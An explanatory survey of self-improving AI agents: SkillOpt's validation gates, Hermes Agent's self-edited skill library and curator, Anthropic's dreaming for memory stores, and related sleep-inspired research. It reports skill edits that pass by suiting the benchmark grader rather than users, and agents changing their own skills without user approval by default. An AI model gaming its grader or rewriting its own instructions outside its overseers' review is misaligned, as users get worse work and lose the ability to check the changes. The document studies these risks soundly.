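SkillOpt's own experiments used validation sets this small. Shen and colleagues report that the mathematics and OfficeQA benchmarks had only 10 to 20 validation tasks in the original split, and they enlarged both sets for their own work. The final scores, however, come from the test tasks. The mathematics benchmark has roughly 120 of these, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain of 29 points over no skill isn't luck. With so few validation tasks, it is doubtful that the gate picked the best candidate, but the exported skill does beat having none.

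### Larger sets, fresh tasks and stricter rules

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With 500 validation tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the luckiest of ten worthless edits would look only about 3 points better than it is. A larger set mainly keeps out edits that do real damage. It doesn't keep out worthless ones, because exact ties become rarer as the set grows, so an edit with no real effect beats the old score nearly half the time. Each test also takes more compute as the number of tasks grows.

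If the software runs the winning skill on 20 fresh tasks that played no part in choosing it, the inflated score will on average fall back to the true 60%. Once the gate has used those tasks to choose between skills, they are no longer fresh. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new tasks with known answers.

A safeguard that takes less compute is to require the candidate to win twice on the same validation tasks. In simulations by Zhou, Peng and colleagues, this reduced the acceptance rate for identical copies to between 6 and 17%. The gate still accepted 55 to 94% of edits that truly solved two more tasks. However, a second run on the same tasks can't detect a skill that works only on those tasks.

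The gate could also compare results task by task instead of comparing averages. A candidate that passes 13 tasks where the old skill passed 12 may have fixed one task and broken none, or fixed five and broken four. SkillOpt's rule treats these the same. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks that only the candidate passes and the tasks that only the current skill passes, then calculates the chance that fair coin flips would produce a split at least that favorable. For five fixed and three broken, the chance is about 36%, so the gate rejects the edit. For eight fixed and none broken, it is 0.4%. The gate can also count a broken task as worse than an unsolved one, and cap the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

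One experiment kept SkillOpt's optimizer and changed only the gate, on five benchmarks with four models. Under SkillOpt's rule, accepted edits made the agent fail between 2% and 46% of the tasks it could already do. The new gate lowered this rate in 19 of 20 cases and matched it in the other, and final scores rose by 8.7 points on average. This is probably the best evidence that gate design matters, since everything else stayed the same. But the new gate's guarantee covers only one comparison at a time, and the gate still reuses the same validation tasks throughout a run.

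ZayxShawn's gate works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 for every task that only the candidate passes, halves it for every task that only the current version passes, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. In experiments on small models' prompts, where no real improvement was available, a gate that accepted any candidate with a higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run. In an audit on 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100% of those changes didn't help, and the weakest model lost about 5 points. The betting gate accepted almost no changes, and performance stayed level.

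But strict gates miss real improvements. If the current skill passes 12 of 20 tasks, the candidate can fix at most eight, and the stake reaches 20 only if it fixes all eight before it breaks any of the other 12. The coin-flip test at the usual 5% level needs at least five fixed tasks and none broken. A team with 20 validation tasks must therefore either accept many useless edits or reject most of the modestly useful ones, unless it gathers more evidence.

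### When the starting skill is already good

Most of SkillOpt's reported gains are relative to an agent with no skill, on fairly short tasks. Zhou, Peng and colleagues tried SkillOpt, GEPA and a third optimizer, SkillAdam, on longer tasks: repairing computer systems through a terminal, serving customers and running business workflows. Every run started from the same published skill, a general procedure for checking work thoroughly before reporting it finished.

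The optimizers produced sixteen new skills with two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. On the test tasks, the new skills averaged 0.1 points above the starting skill. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt's skills scored 11.1 points below the starting skill on the terminal tasks, 2.7 above it on customer service and 3.3 below it on business workflows. The terminal figure is rough because it comes from only 18 tasks, each run three times. On the validation tasks, the gains reported for SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek were 3 to 17 points. In simulated runs where every candidate was a copy of the starting skill, gains this large appeared by chance more than half the time.

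These results are compatible with the original ones. When Zhou, Peng and colleagues started from a three-word skill instead, SkillOpt raised GPT-6-Luna's score on business workflows by 18.3 points, but only to about the level it reached when it started from the published skill. SkillOpt seems much better at supplying a missing procedure than at improving one that already works.

The new skills also made the agent more expensive to run, because the optimizers kept adding rules and the agent read about 16% more input than with the starting skill. Of 97 edits whose effect on length the researchers could check, 91 made the skill longer. About half of the added rules told the agent to re-check something, and none told it to read less. SkillOpt's gate doesn't take expense or speed into account, so it accepts an edit that helps the agent solve one more task even if the edit makes every task slower.

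### Where a passing score misleads

As in the Self-Harness experiment, some edits may pass SkillOpt's gate only because they happen to suit the validation tasks. The record of rejected edits adds to this risk because it shows the optimizer how much each one lowered the score. SkillOpt's separate test tasks can reveal overfitting to the validation tasks, but not to the grader, because the same grader scores both sets.

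One of SkillOpt's spreadsheet rules may suit the benchmark better than it suits users. The rule has the agent write computed values even when the request mentions formulas, which raises the score on both validation and test tasks because SpreadsheetBench checks the values in cells. But a user who asks for a formula usually wants the result to update when the data change, and a fixed number won't. The mathematics skill also includes a rule to prefer the strongest justified statement among the multiple-choice options, which won't help with problems without options.

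Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits tasks with reliable automatic checks, and that open-ended work may need people or models as judges. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) tries to avoid the need for such judges in conversations. It trains a skill that predicts how users will react, and accepts an edit only if the predictions improve on held-out conversations. Edits can then be checked automatically, but the test measures how well the skill predicts user satisfaction rather than how good the answers are.

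The experiments also ran for only a few epochs on fixed sets of tasks, whereas *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) later compared SkillOpt with four other methods as experience accumulated. In daily use, an agent's tasks keep changing. Microsoft has since adapted the method to that setting with SkillOpt-Sleep. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates its preview to June 15, 2026. According to skills.sh's *skillopt-sleep*, the tool reviews a user's past Claude Code sessions, optionally at night, and reruns recurring tasks. By default it keeps only changes that raise a held-out score, and it leaves the agent's live files alone until the user adopts the changes or turns on automatic adoption. One person may well have fewer than 20 recurring tasks, so the user's own review of a proposed edit could matter more than the score.

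## How Hermes Agent maintains its own skill library

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent that writes and edits its own skills during ordinary use. People run it on a laptop or a rented server and send it requests from a terminal or through apps such as Telegram and Slack. Nous Research, the lab that develops it, says in *Hermes Agent* that it "gets more capable the longer it runs". By default, Hermes saves a change to a skill immediately without testing it, whereas SkillOpt-Sleep reruns a user's recurring tasks before keeping a change.

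### What prompts a new skill or an edit

Hermes has standing instructions to record any non-trivial procedure it works out. Nous Research's *Skills System* lists three occasions for doing so: when the agent has found a multi-step procedure worth repeating, when it has found a working approach after failed attempts, and when the user has corrected its approach. A user can also request a skill with the /learn command and point the agent to a folder, a web page or the conversation so far.

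About every ten turns, Hermes also starts a copy of the agent in the background to decide which skills and memory notes to add or change, so saving them doesn't rely on the agent stopping mid-task. According to *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents' skills can go wrong, a counter triggers this review, and the counter restarts whenever the agent edits a skill or the review runs. The review therefore runs whether the work went well or badly, and the model has to judge which from the conversation.

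According to the release notes in Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.12.0 (v2026.4.30)* (2026), the review can use only the tools for memory and skills, with no access to a command line or the web. This limits the damage it can do, but it also prevents the review from testing a command before writing it into a skill. The review also prefers to update the skill the agent has just loaded, so if a task failed because the agent loaded the wrong skill, the correction could go in the wrong file.

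Most edits are patches, which replace one passage of a file. Like Warp, Nous Research wants general rules rather than records of incidents, so a skill should state a pitfall once, with a short reason, and leave out dates and issue numbers. An automatic checker warns the agent, but never blocks the edit, when a file is full of issue numbers, a skill has more than 60 reference files, or a main file is longer than about 24,000 characters.

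### What waits for approval

By default, Hermes edits its skills without the user's approval. If the user turns on the write_approval setting, Hermes holds back every change, including deletions, until the user has compared the old and new text and accepted or rejected the change. Nous Research suggests the setting for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned.

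Without it, the background review can rewrite almost anything in the library. Nous Research's *Curator* distinguishes the right to edit a skill from the right to archive it, which means moving it out of the agent's reach:

| Kind of skill | Can the background review edit it? | Can the curator archive it for lack of use? |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the background review | Yes | Yes |
| Written by the agent during a conversation | Yes | Only if the user hands it over |
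| Written by the user | Yes | Only if the user hands it over |
| Supplied with Hermes | Yes | Only if the user turns this on |
| Installed from a public collection | Yes | No |
| Pinned by the user | Yes | No |

Pinning a skill doesn't guarantee that its wording will stay the same. In version 0.12 the agent couldn't write to a pinned skill at all, but now a pin only prevents deletion and archiving, so that the agent can keep improving the text. A patch can delete the one line the user needed, which may be as bad for them as losing the file.

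When the review changes a skill from a public collection, Hermes also treats that skill as locally modified, and ordinary updates no longer overwrite it. Even a small patch can therefore leave the user without the author's later fixes.

Hermes records each change to its skill library in a ledger, with the old and new versions of the files and whether the user, the agent or a background process made the change. The user can undo a single entry without touching anything else. But if Hermes fails to write an entry, the edit still goes through.

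### The curator

An agent that saves a skill after every new problem soon has dozens of narrow, overlapping skills, which clutter the list it chooses from and use up tokens. Hermes Agent version 0.12, released on April 30, 2026, introduced the curator, a background process that tidies the library.

The curator runs when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. On a new installation, it waits a week before its first run so that the user can pin skills or turn the curator off. Skills start out active. The curator marks a skill stale after 14 days without use and moves it to an archive folder after 30. Earlier versions waited 30 and 90 days, and one passage of the documentation still gives those figures. The curator skips any skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the user has paused the job. It also won't archive a skill with no recorded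 uses until it is at least 14 days old, because zero uses is "absence of evidence, not proof the skill is disposable".

Hermes counts how often the agent opened each skill, how often the software loaded it into a conversation, and how often somebody patched it. It also records when each of these last happened.

The curator manages only part of the skill library. A sample status report from Nous Research lists 43 managed skills and 112 unmanaged ones. Of the unmanaged skills, the agent wrote 78 during conversations, and the other 34 date from before Hermes recorded who may curate a skill. The user can hand unmanaged skills over to the curator, but the time they went unused before the handover still counts, so the curator may archive some of them on its next run.

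A second stage uses a model to merge near-duplicates. The model reads the managed skills and chooses whether to keep, patch, merge or archive each one. When it merges several narrow skills into a broad one, it must move any scripts and templates they need and correct the paths to them. A full pass typically takes 50 to 100 model calls. Merging was part of the curator's standard run at launch, but the release after version 0.16.0 (June 5) made it optional. Nous Research (2026) gives cost as the reason, since routine curation now uses no tokens.

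After each run, the curator writes a report of what it changed, with a list of old and new names if it merged anything. A user can ask for a trial run that produces the report and changes nothing. To return an archived skill's folder to the active library, the user types "hermes curator restore" and the skill's name. The command fails if a bundled or publicly shared skill has since taken the same name. The archive has no expiry date unless the user sets one, and even then Hermes deletes nothing until the user runs a separate command.

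Merges become harder to undo over time. Hermes copies the whole library before each merging pass, but by default it keeps only the two latest copies. With weekly merges, those copies go back about two weeks. To undo an older merge, the user has to find the individual changes in the ledger, which drops its oldest entries if it exceeds its size limit.

### CodeCut's test

In *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a CodeCut newsletter article, the tester ran Hermes on a laptop-sized model, qwen3-coder:30b, and gave it a broken Python script meant to train a simple classifier on survey data. The script crashed because the data contained numbers with commas, region names and missing values. Without mentioning skills, the tester asked Hermes to run the script, read each error and keep editing until it printed an accuracy.

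The agent fixed the script in 14 tool calls. It also wrote a skill called data-cleaning-for-machine-learning without being asked. To test the merging stage, the tester then created three overlapping skills by hand, such as clean-csv-basic and clean-csv-commas, and asked for a trial run. The curator proposed merging all three into the one the agent had written. Archiving a skill by hand also worked.

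The test confirmed that Hermes creates skills without being asked and can recognize obvious duplicates. CodeCut calls the new skill useful, but the article doesn't describe the agent using it on a second task. The merge was only a trial run, so there was no merged skill to try.

The repaired script reported an accuracy of 1.0, but the original script trained the classifier and scored it on the same rows. If the agent left that part unchanged, the perfect score shows little about how well the classifier would do on new data. An agent that saves a skill because a script finally ran could save a flawed method along with the fixes.

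The agent announced this skill in its reply to the user, so it probably wrote the skill during the task and not in the background review. If so, the curator would not manage it under the current rules unless the user handed it over.

### What a usage count leaves out

A skill's value over a given period is roughly the number of times the agent uses it multiplied by the average gain per use. Hermes records the number of uses but has no estimate of the average gain.

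A skill can be used often without improving the agent's results. The agent picks skills by their one-line descriptions, so a broadly worded skill will be loaded for many tasks whatever the file contains. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a stream of 200 grid puzzles built on 25 hidden rules, each of which appeared eight times with new grids. Every wrong answer and every worked example the agent requested counted against its score. An agent that had stored a rule could have solved later puzzles with almost no penalty. Hermes, running on GPT-6 Luna, loaded its skills every time a rule came back. But the skills held only general advice, and loading them made no difference to its score, even though the curator would have ranked them among the most valuable in the library because they were used so often.

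The default instructions left Hermes to judge what was worth keeping, and it judged badly in this unfamiliar setting, though it was able to store something better. When the researchers told Hermes and two other agents to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples and save it for reuse, the agents spent 62 to 72% less on new puzzles with familiar rules than the same agents did with their files wiped before each puzzle. When Hermes was told only to save liberally, its spending fell by 18%, which was within the range of chance.

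The opposite case is a skill that the agent rarely needs but that matters a lot when it does. Suppose that on March 1 the agent helps a small company undo a faulty software release, and the background review saves the steps as a skill. The next few releases go well, so the skill goes unused. The curator marks it stale in mid-March and archives it in early April. On April 20 a release takes the company's website down, and the agent has to work out the steps again while customers wait. The files are still on the disk, but the skill no longer appears in the agent's list, and the user may not know that the files exist.

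A pin would have saved this skill, but only if the user had thought of it in advance. The exemption for scheduled jobs protects a procedure for an annual audit, because someone can schedule the audit, but it doesn't help with emergencies. Protection also depends on where the skill came from. Nous Research's example of a skill to share with a team is a deployment runbook that covers rollback. The curator would never archive that runbook if the user had installed it from the team's collection, but it could archive the same text after 30 days if the background review had written it.

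Lack of use is a better reason to archive a narrow skill that duplicates another than to archive one with no substitute. Archiving a skill with no substitute removes only one line from the list, which seems too small a benefit to justify losing an emergency procedure.

### Low cost, no test

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that expert skills lost value when models rewrote them without feedback, and it notes that Hermes "edits skills without a test by default". The loss that Guo and colleagues measured may not apply to Hermes's everyday edits, because these follow a real session, sometimes a user's correction, and a patch usually changes one passage. Merging is closer to their experiment, because a model rereads a set of skills and rewrites them without working on a task. Nous Research made merging optional to save money, which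 probably also removed Hermes's riskiest edits from the default setup.

Some evidence suggests that Hermes as a whole helps. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had eight models run a simulated online shop for a year, using either Hermes in its default configuration or a minimal agent loop, with three runs of each. The shops ended with 53% more net assets on average under Hermes, and seven of the eight models did better with it. But Hermes also adds code execution, planning and memory, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the skills.

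In the same runs, one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, made the kind of mistake a test might catch. It wrongly inferred that removing its weaker products would send more customers to the rest, but in the simulation each product had its own demand. The agent kept to this belief, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Shi and colleagues cite this as an example of a local error that became a lasting policy through the agent's memory.

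Testing every edit the way SkillOpt does would take a lot of compute for one person. Comparing the old and new versions of a skill on 20 tasks takes 40 runs, to check a patch that may have taken a single call to write. Most users also have no set of tasks with known answers. Hermes instead makes changes easy to reverse, which takes very little compute but works only if somebody notices the problem. A user whose agent has become slower or clumsier would have to suspect a skill, find the right entry in the ledger and undo it. Users would find it even harder to notice that a needed skill had been archived, because the agent carries on without it.

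Hermes could keep testing manageable by using its usage counts to choose which skills to test. It could take the few skills it loads most often, occasionally repeat a task without them, and compare the results. A handful of such comparisons might have been enough to raise doubts about the usefulness of the puzzle skills that Lenton and colleagues examined.

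## How Anthropic's dreaming reviews past sessions

Anthropic's dreaming rereads transcripts of past sessions as well as stored notes, so the model can compare a note with the record of what happened. When Hermes's curator merges skills, by contrast, its model works from the skill files. Anthropic announced dreaming on May 6, 2026, at its Code with Claude conference, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers who don't want to build the surrounding software themselves.

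Dreaming is still a research preview. In June, its documentation, Anthropic's *Dreams*, told developers to request access and listed three models that could run a dream. The current version lists ten, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and changes the stated duration of a dream from tens of minutes to up to a few hours.

### Why notes pile up

An agent on this service writes notes to its memory store as it works, recording whatever seems useful for the current task. Anthropic says that over many sessions the store fills with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries.

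Suppose an agent prepares a company's invoices. In March, it notes that a client called Alder wants invoices emailed as PDFs. In an April session, it doesn't open that note and writes the same thing in another file. In June, Alder switches to an upload portal, and the agent records this in a file about portals during a third session. The memory store now has a duplicate and a contradiction, and what the agent does in July depends on which file it opens.

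The agent was not careless in any of these sessions. Checking every old note before writing a new one would have taken time away from the invoices, and nobody could have known in March what Alder would want in June. Anthropic compares the problem to Kierkegaard's remark that people understand life backward but have to live it forward. Some notes are also wrong from the start, and later sessions keep using them. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes an agent playing Pokémon that went in circles because it had written down the wrong location for a building, until a dream corrected the note.

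Sharing a store between agents makes contradictions more likely. With Anthropic's system, a developer's program can have an edit applied only if the note hasn't changed since the program last read it. This stops two writers from overwriting each other, but they can still put conflicting facts in different notes. A store also holds at most 2,000 notes, and the agent can't create more once it is full, so Anthropic suggests running a dream before then.

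### A dream as a job

To start a dream, a developer submits one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and chooses a model. The service clones the store, and the model reorganizes the clone without changing the original. The model checks the existing notes, searches the session transcripts for patterns, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights.

In the invoice example, the model would probably merge the three notes on Alder into one that says to use the portal. It might also find that a portal rejected the agent's first upload in nine of forty sessions, for several different clients, because the filename contained a space. The agent fixed the problem in a minute each time, so it had little reason to write it down. SiliconANGLE contrasts dreaming with compaction, which summarizes one conversation with one agent, while a dream can draw on the work of many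 agents.

According to the documentation, a dream replaces a contradicted entry with the latest value. This is a sensible default, but the latest value may be an exception. If Alder's portal broke down for a day in August and someone there asked for a PDF instead, the newest instruction in the transcripts would be the wrong one to keep. The model has to infer from the conversation that the request was temporary.

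The dream runs as a session, so the developer can watch what it reads and writes, and view its transcript afterwards. If the job fails or the developer cancels it, the unfinished output store remains available for inspection. Anthropic charges its normal token rates, so the cost rises roughly in line with the number and length of the transcripts reviewed. The company advises starting with a small batch.

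Offline review also requires someone to keep the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't offer dreaming to customers whose contracts forbid it from retaining their data, unless those customers host the agents themselves.

### Steering, adopting and undoing a dream

The developer can add written instructions, which the June documentation limited to 4,096 characters, telling the model what to focus on, what to leave unchanged or how to organize the new store. In Anthropic's example, the model is told to focus on coding-style preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes. Asking the model to change a particular sentence usually has no effect, because it builds the new store from all of its inputs rather than editing the old text line by line. Anyone who wants to correct a single figure has to edit the new store directly.

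Instructing the model to preserve a passage doesn't guarantee that it will. An owner who needs to keep certain wording could put it in a separate store that agents can read but not change, and leave that store out of the dream. A session can have up to eight stores attached.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreaming can update memory automatically or let the owner review changes first. The documentation describes no setting for choosing between these options. A dream always produces a separate memory store, which the owner attaches to future sessions or discards. Updating automatically therefore seems to mean using a program that attaches the new store as soon as the dream finishes, which Anthropic's sample code does in a few lines.

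Dreaming doesn't test the new store on tasks before the next session uses it, unless the developer builds such a test. SkillOpt, by contrast, runs the agent with each edited skill before keeping it. Because the old and new stores are both complete, the developer can easily run the same tasks with each and compare the results. Without that test, the only check is a person reading the new store, who may miss a bad change.

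The handover can also lose notes. The service clones the old store near the start of a dream, so the new store probably won't include any notes agents write during the hours the dream takes. The owner can attach both stores to later sessions, but that brings back some of the duplicates and contradictions.

The owner can undo a change to a single note by copying back an earlier version, or undo a whole dream by attaching the old store again. The service keeps a log of each note's versions even after an agent deletes the note, and Anthropic's *Memory Versions* shows that each entry records who made the change.

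That second way works only while the old store is still usable. For stores that are filling up, Anthropic recommends switching to the dream's output and then archiving or deleting the original. Archiving is permanent and prevents new sessions from attaching the store, so going back would mean copying its notes into a new one. Deleting the store removes both the notes and their history. Owners who want to be able to roll back should wait to archive or delete the old store until they know the new one works well.

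### What early customers reported

Anthropic's announcement gives results for dreaming from only one customer, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey uses dreaming to help its agents remember workarounds for certain file types and how particular tools tend to behave. According to the announcement, completion rates "went up ~6x in their tests".

Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were tested, what counted as completion, or whether the comparison was with ordinary memory or no memory at all. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so if it rose sixfold, Harvey's agents had been completing at most about 17% of the test tasks. An agent that fails this often may be running into the same obstacle repeatedly, such as a file it can't open, and one good note could then fix many failures. An agent that already completes 80% of its tasks can raise that rate by at most a quarter.

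Some accounts of self-improving agents also cite a 97% fall in errors at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company. That figure comes from Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which credits it to memory and doesn't mention dreaming. It refers to first-pass errors, and Rakuten also reported 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Managed Agents Memory* (2026) dates the public release of memory to April 23, about two weeks before dreaming launched.

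The two are easy to confuse because Rakuten's statement says that its agents "distill lessons from every session", which sounds like dreaming. If anything, the figure makes dreaming harder to justify at Rakuten, because a later review can remove at most three of every 100 errors if notes written during work already remove the other 97. Anthropic doesn't explain how Rakuten counted errors either, so this figure is no more reliable than Harvey's.

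### Two memory systems in the brain

Anthropic's analogy to sleep goes beyond the name "dreaming." Its *The components of agent memory* opens with the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that captures experiences as they happen. In 机器之心's account, an agent's transcripts correspond to this capture, and dreaming corresponds to the replay during sleep and quiet rest, when the brain integrates recent experiences into the neocortex, its main store of knowledge.

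The essay links to a classic source for this picture, *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995). The paper draws partly on the case of HM, a patient who had lost large parts of the hippocampus on both sides to surgery. HM could barely form new memories of events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but kept older memories and normal intelligence. In some severe cases of this kind, the memory loss goes back 15 years or more.

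Animal experiments suggest that memories depend less on the hippocampus as they age. Rats performed no better than chance when researchers damaged their hippocampus within a day of learning, but did much better when the damage came later. If memories only faded, the rats with the most recent memories should have done best.

McClelland and colleagues asked why the brain would use such a slow process. They found an answer in artificial neural networks, which store everything they learn in the same set of connections. A made-up network shows the difficulty with this. It has two inputs, "is a bird" and "has long wings", and it predicts whether an animal can fly by adding the weights of the inputs that apply. An output of 1 means yes and 0 means no.

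Both weights start at 0.5. A gull is a bird with long wings, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The network then trains only on a penguin, a bird without long wings, until the penguin scores 0. Only the "is a bird" weight affects the penguin's score, so training pushes that weight to 0. This also lowers the gull's score to 0.5, which is wrong. If training alternates between the two animals instead, the weights settle at 0 for "is a bird" and 1 for "has long wings", and both scores are correct.

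Researchers call the damage catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. In McClelland and colleagues' theory, the brain avoids it by dividing learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus learns new things quickly without disturbing the neocortex, then reinstates them in the neocortex many times, interleaved with other memories. Each reinstatement changes the connections in the neocortex only a little, so it can absorb new experiences and keep the general structure it has learned from old ones.

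A simulation in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* shows a similar effect. Training a new memory in the same neurons damaged an old one, and enough further training could erase it, but a period of simulated sleep improved both memories. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* reviews evidence that consolidation involves processes inside neurons and within single brain regions, as well as an exchange between hippocampus and neocortex.

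### Sleep-time compute

Dreaming's more direct ancestor is an engineering technique called sleep-time compute. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic credits the idea to researchers at Letta, which builds agents with memory, and the University of California, Berkeley. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model often has the background material long before anyone asks a question. A coding agent, for example, has the code but sits idle until the programmer types something.

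Normally a model receives the background c and the question q together and reasons its way to an answer a within some budget B of tokens:

T_B(q, c) → a

With sleep-time compute, the model first rewrites the background into a more useful version c′, before it knows the question. It then answers with a much smaller budget b:

S(c) → c′, and later T_b(q, c′) → a

One test problem describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model is later asked how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. Before then, it can use the rules to work out that the second player wins if the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, so it only has to count those sizes once the question arrives.

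Models needed about a fifth of the tokens at answer time to reach the same accuracy on grade-school word problems and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using more compute in advance raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and up to 18% on the AIME problems.

Preparation also costs money, so it is most worthwhile when several questions share the same background. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token generated at answer time costs ten times as much as one generated in advance, because users want fast replies. Suppose preparation takes S tokens and serves N questions, and each answer takes b tokens with preparation or B without it. The average cost per question is then S/N + 10b with preparation and 10B without. If we invent values of S = 5,000, B = 500 and b = 100, a single question costs 6,000 units with preparation and 5,000 without. With ten questions,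 the average cost with preparation drops to 1,500. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, preparation reduced the average cost by a factor of up to 2.5 with ten questions per background.

When models had a large budget at answer time, ordinary reasoning did slightly better than the method on the word problems, perhaps because the prepared text included irrelevant material. The same happened in a test on software changes. The method helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background.

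This supports using idle time to prepare for likely questions. It is weaker evidence for dreaming, because the background in the mathematics experiments was correct, so the model had no old mistakes to find or contradictory notes to reconcile.

### Google's sleep changes the weights

Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026) uses the same vocabulary for a quite different method, in which both stages train the model. The method comes from *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026).

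The first stage, memory consolidation, applies to a model whose layers update at different speeds. Fast layers hold recent information but soon lose it. Before a fast layer updates, the system activates a small set of new weights in a slower layer. It then trains the expanded model to reproduce the outputs of the model's earlier state. This training changes only the new weights, which protects the old ones from interference.

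In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. The system selects some of this material and, unlike Anthropic's dreaming, tests each piece by training a separate copy of the model on it. It then rewards the pieces that make the copy perform better.

In one experiment, the model had to absorb a passage and later answer questions without seeing it. The full method scored 48.9%, compared with 35.7% without the dreaming stage and 31.9% for the original model. This is good evidence that Google's kind of dreaming helps a model absorb facts into its weights, but we can't tell from it whether rewriting a folder of notes helps. Behrouz and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe sleep-time compute as applying compute to the context rather than to training the model.

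### Does the comparison with sleep hold up?

The theory of complementary learning systems is directly relevant to Google's framework, because a network that keeps changing its weights can overwrite what it learned earlier. Files don't have this problem, since saving a note about penguins doesn't change the note about gulls. An agent could add a thousand notes in an afternoon without damaging an old one, so it doesn't need slow, repeated replay to protect them.

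A memory store can also fail when the agent opens the wrong note, finds two that disagree, or fills its context with notes it doesn't need. These failures could be called a kind of interference, since notes compete for the agent's limited context. The remedy is to delete, merge and index the notes, but the theory is little help in doing that well.

Dreaming can bring back the risk of losing old information, which keeping notes in files otherwise avoids. Adding a note leaves the others unchanged, but a model that rewrites the whole store may drop or distort any of them. Anthropic's use of a separate output store is a sensible protection against this, and it isn't modeled on the brain.

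In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) tested a different theory of sleep on an agent with a text memory. Hoel proposed in 2021 that dreams distort the day's events so that the brain doesn't learn them too literally, much as engineers add noise to training data. Zou gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation. Each night the model rewrote its memory from the day's transcript, within a size limit. In some runs, Zou corrupted part of the transcript first.

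No corrupted version did better than a clean rewrite at applying old lessons to new tasks, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. When Zou inserted passages of *Moby-Dick*, the model identified them as out of place and left them out. When Zou replaced details with plausible wrong ones in 40% of the messages, recall fell from 76% to 60%. If the messages contained both the right detail and a wrong one, the model often stored the wrong one, and the agent answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 75% after a clean rewrite.

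An agent with the clean rewrite recalled 76%, compared with 14% for one that kept only the most recent messages that fit under the limit. This is a weak baseline, however, since an agent that takes notes while it works would surely remember more. Zou therefore shows that a rewritten memory is much better than a truncated one, but not that a nightly review improves on notes the agent has already made.

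### The case for offline review without the biology

The best argument for reviewing notes later is that the reviewer has more information. During the March session, the agent had to guess which facts about Alder would still matter in June. A model that reads the transcripts in July can see which notes the agent used in later sessions, which ones misled it, and what it had to look up again because it wasn't in the notes. By comparing sessions, the model can also recognize that nine rejected uploads in forty sessions are a pattern worth recording, even if each rejection looks like bad luck in its own transcript.

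Reviewing sessions offline also has practical advantages. An agent in the middle of a task has a user waiting and a context full of material for that task. An offline pass can take two hours, use a stronger model and produce a draft for someone to test before any agent relies on it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much future work resembles past work, as Lin and colleagues found with predictable questions. An agent that prepares the same invoices every month has more to gain than one that gets an unrelated request each day.

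None of this helps if the transcripts are wrong. A dream may turn a false report that an invoice was sent into a note on how to send invoices, just as Zou's agent stored plausible errors as facts. A developer could reduce this risk by having the agent check the portal before each session ends, so that the transcript includes the actual outcome.

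## What Anthropic's experiments on memory and dreaming found

When Anthropic launched dreaming in May 2026, the only result it published was one customer's report of a sixfold rise in completion rates. On November 6, Anthropic described its own experiments in *The components of agent memory*. Several of them cover only the notes an agent takes as it works, not dreaming. Those experiments can show whether memory is useful, but an agent that already takes good notes might gain nothing from an offline review, so evidence for dreaming has to come from the other experiments.

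### Learning a database one question at a time

The first experiment used Continual Learning Bench 1.0, or CL-Bench, which tests whether an agent can use memory to improve over a long series of tasks. In its database task, the agent runs queries to answer one question after another. After each attempt, it sees the correct answer and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, so only the folder of notes carries over.

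Suppose the agent calculates total sales for March, and its answer turns out to be 100 times too high. It guesses that the database stores prices in cents, confirms this with a query, and writes a rule about cents in its notes. The next time a question involves money, it can apply the rule immediately.

Anthropic's older models completed only part of this process. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files, each with a few unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had verified. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed once the grader had accepted them, and wrote corrections when it had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete the process by writing tested rules, usually with a reason to trust each rule and a warning about pitfalls.

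박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of the article, gives the mean reward, the benchmark's average score, with and without the notes:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

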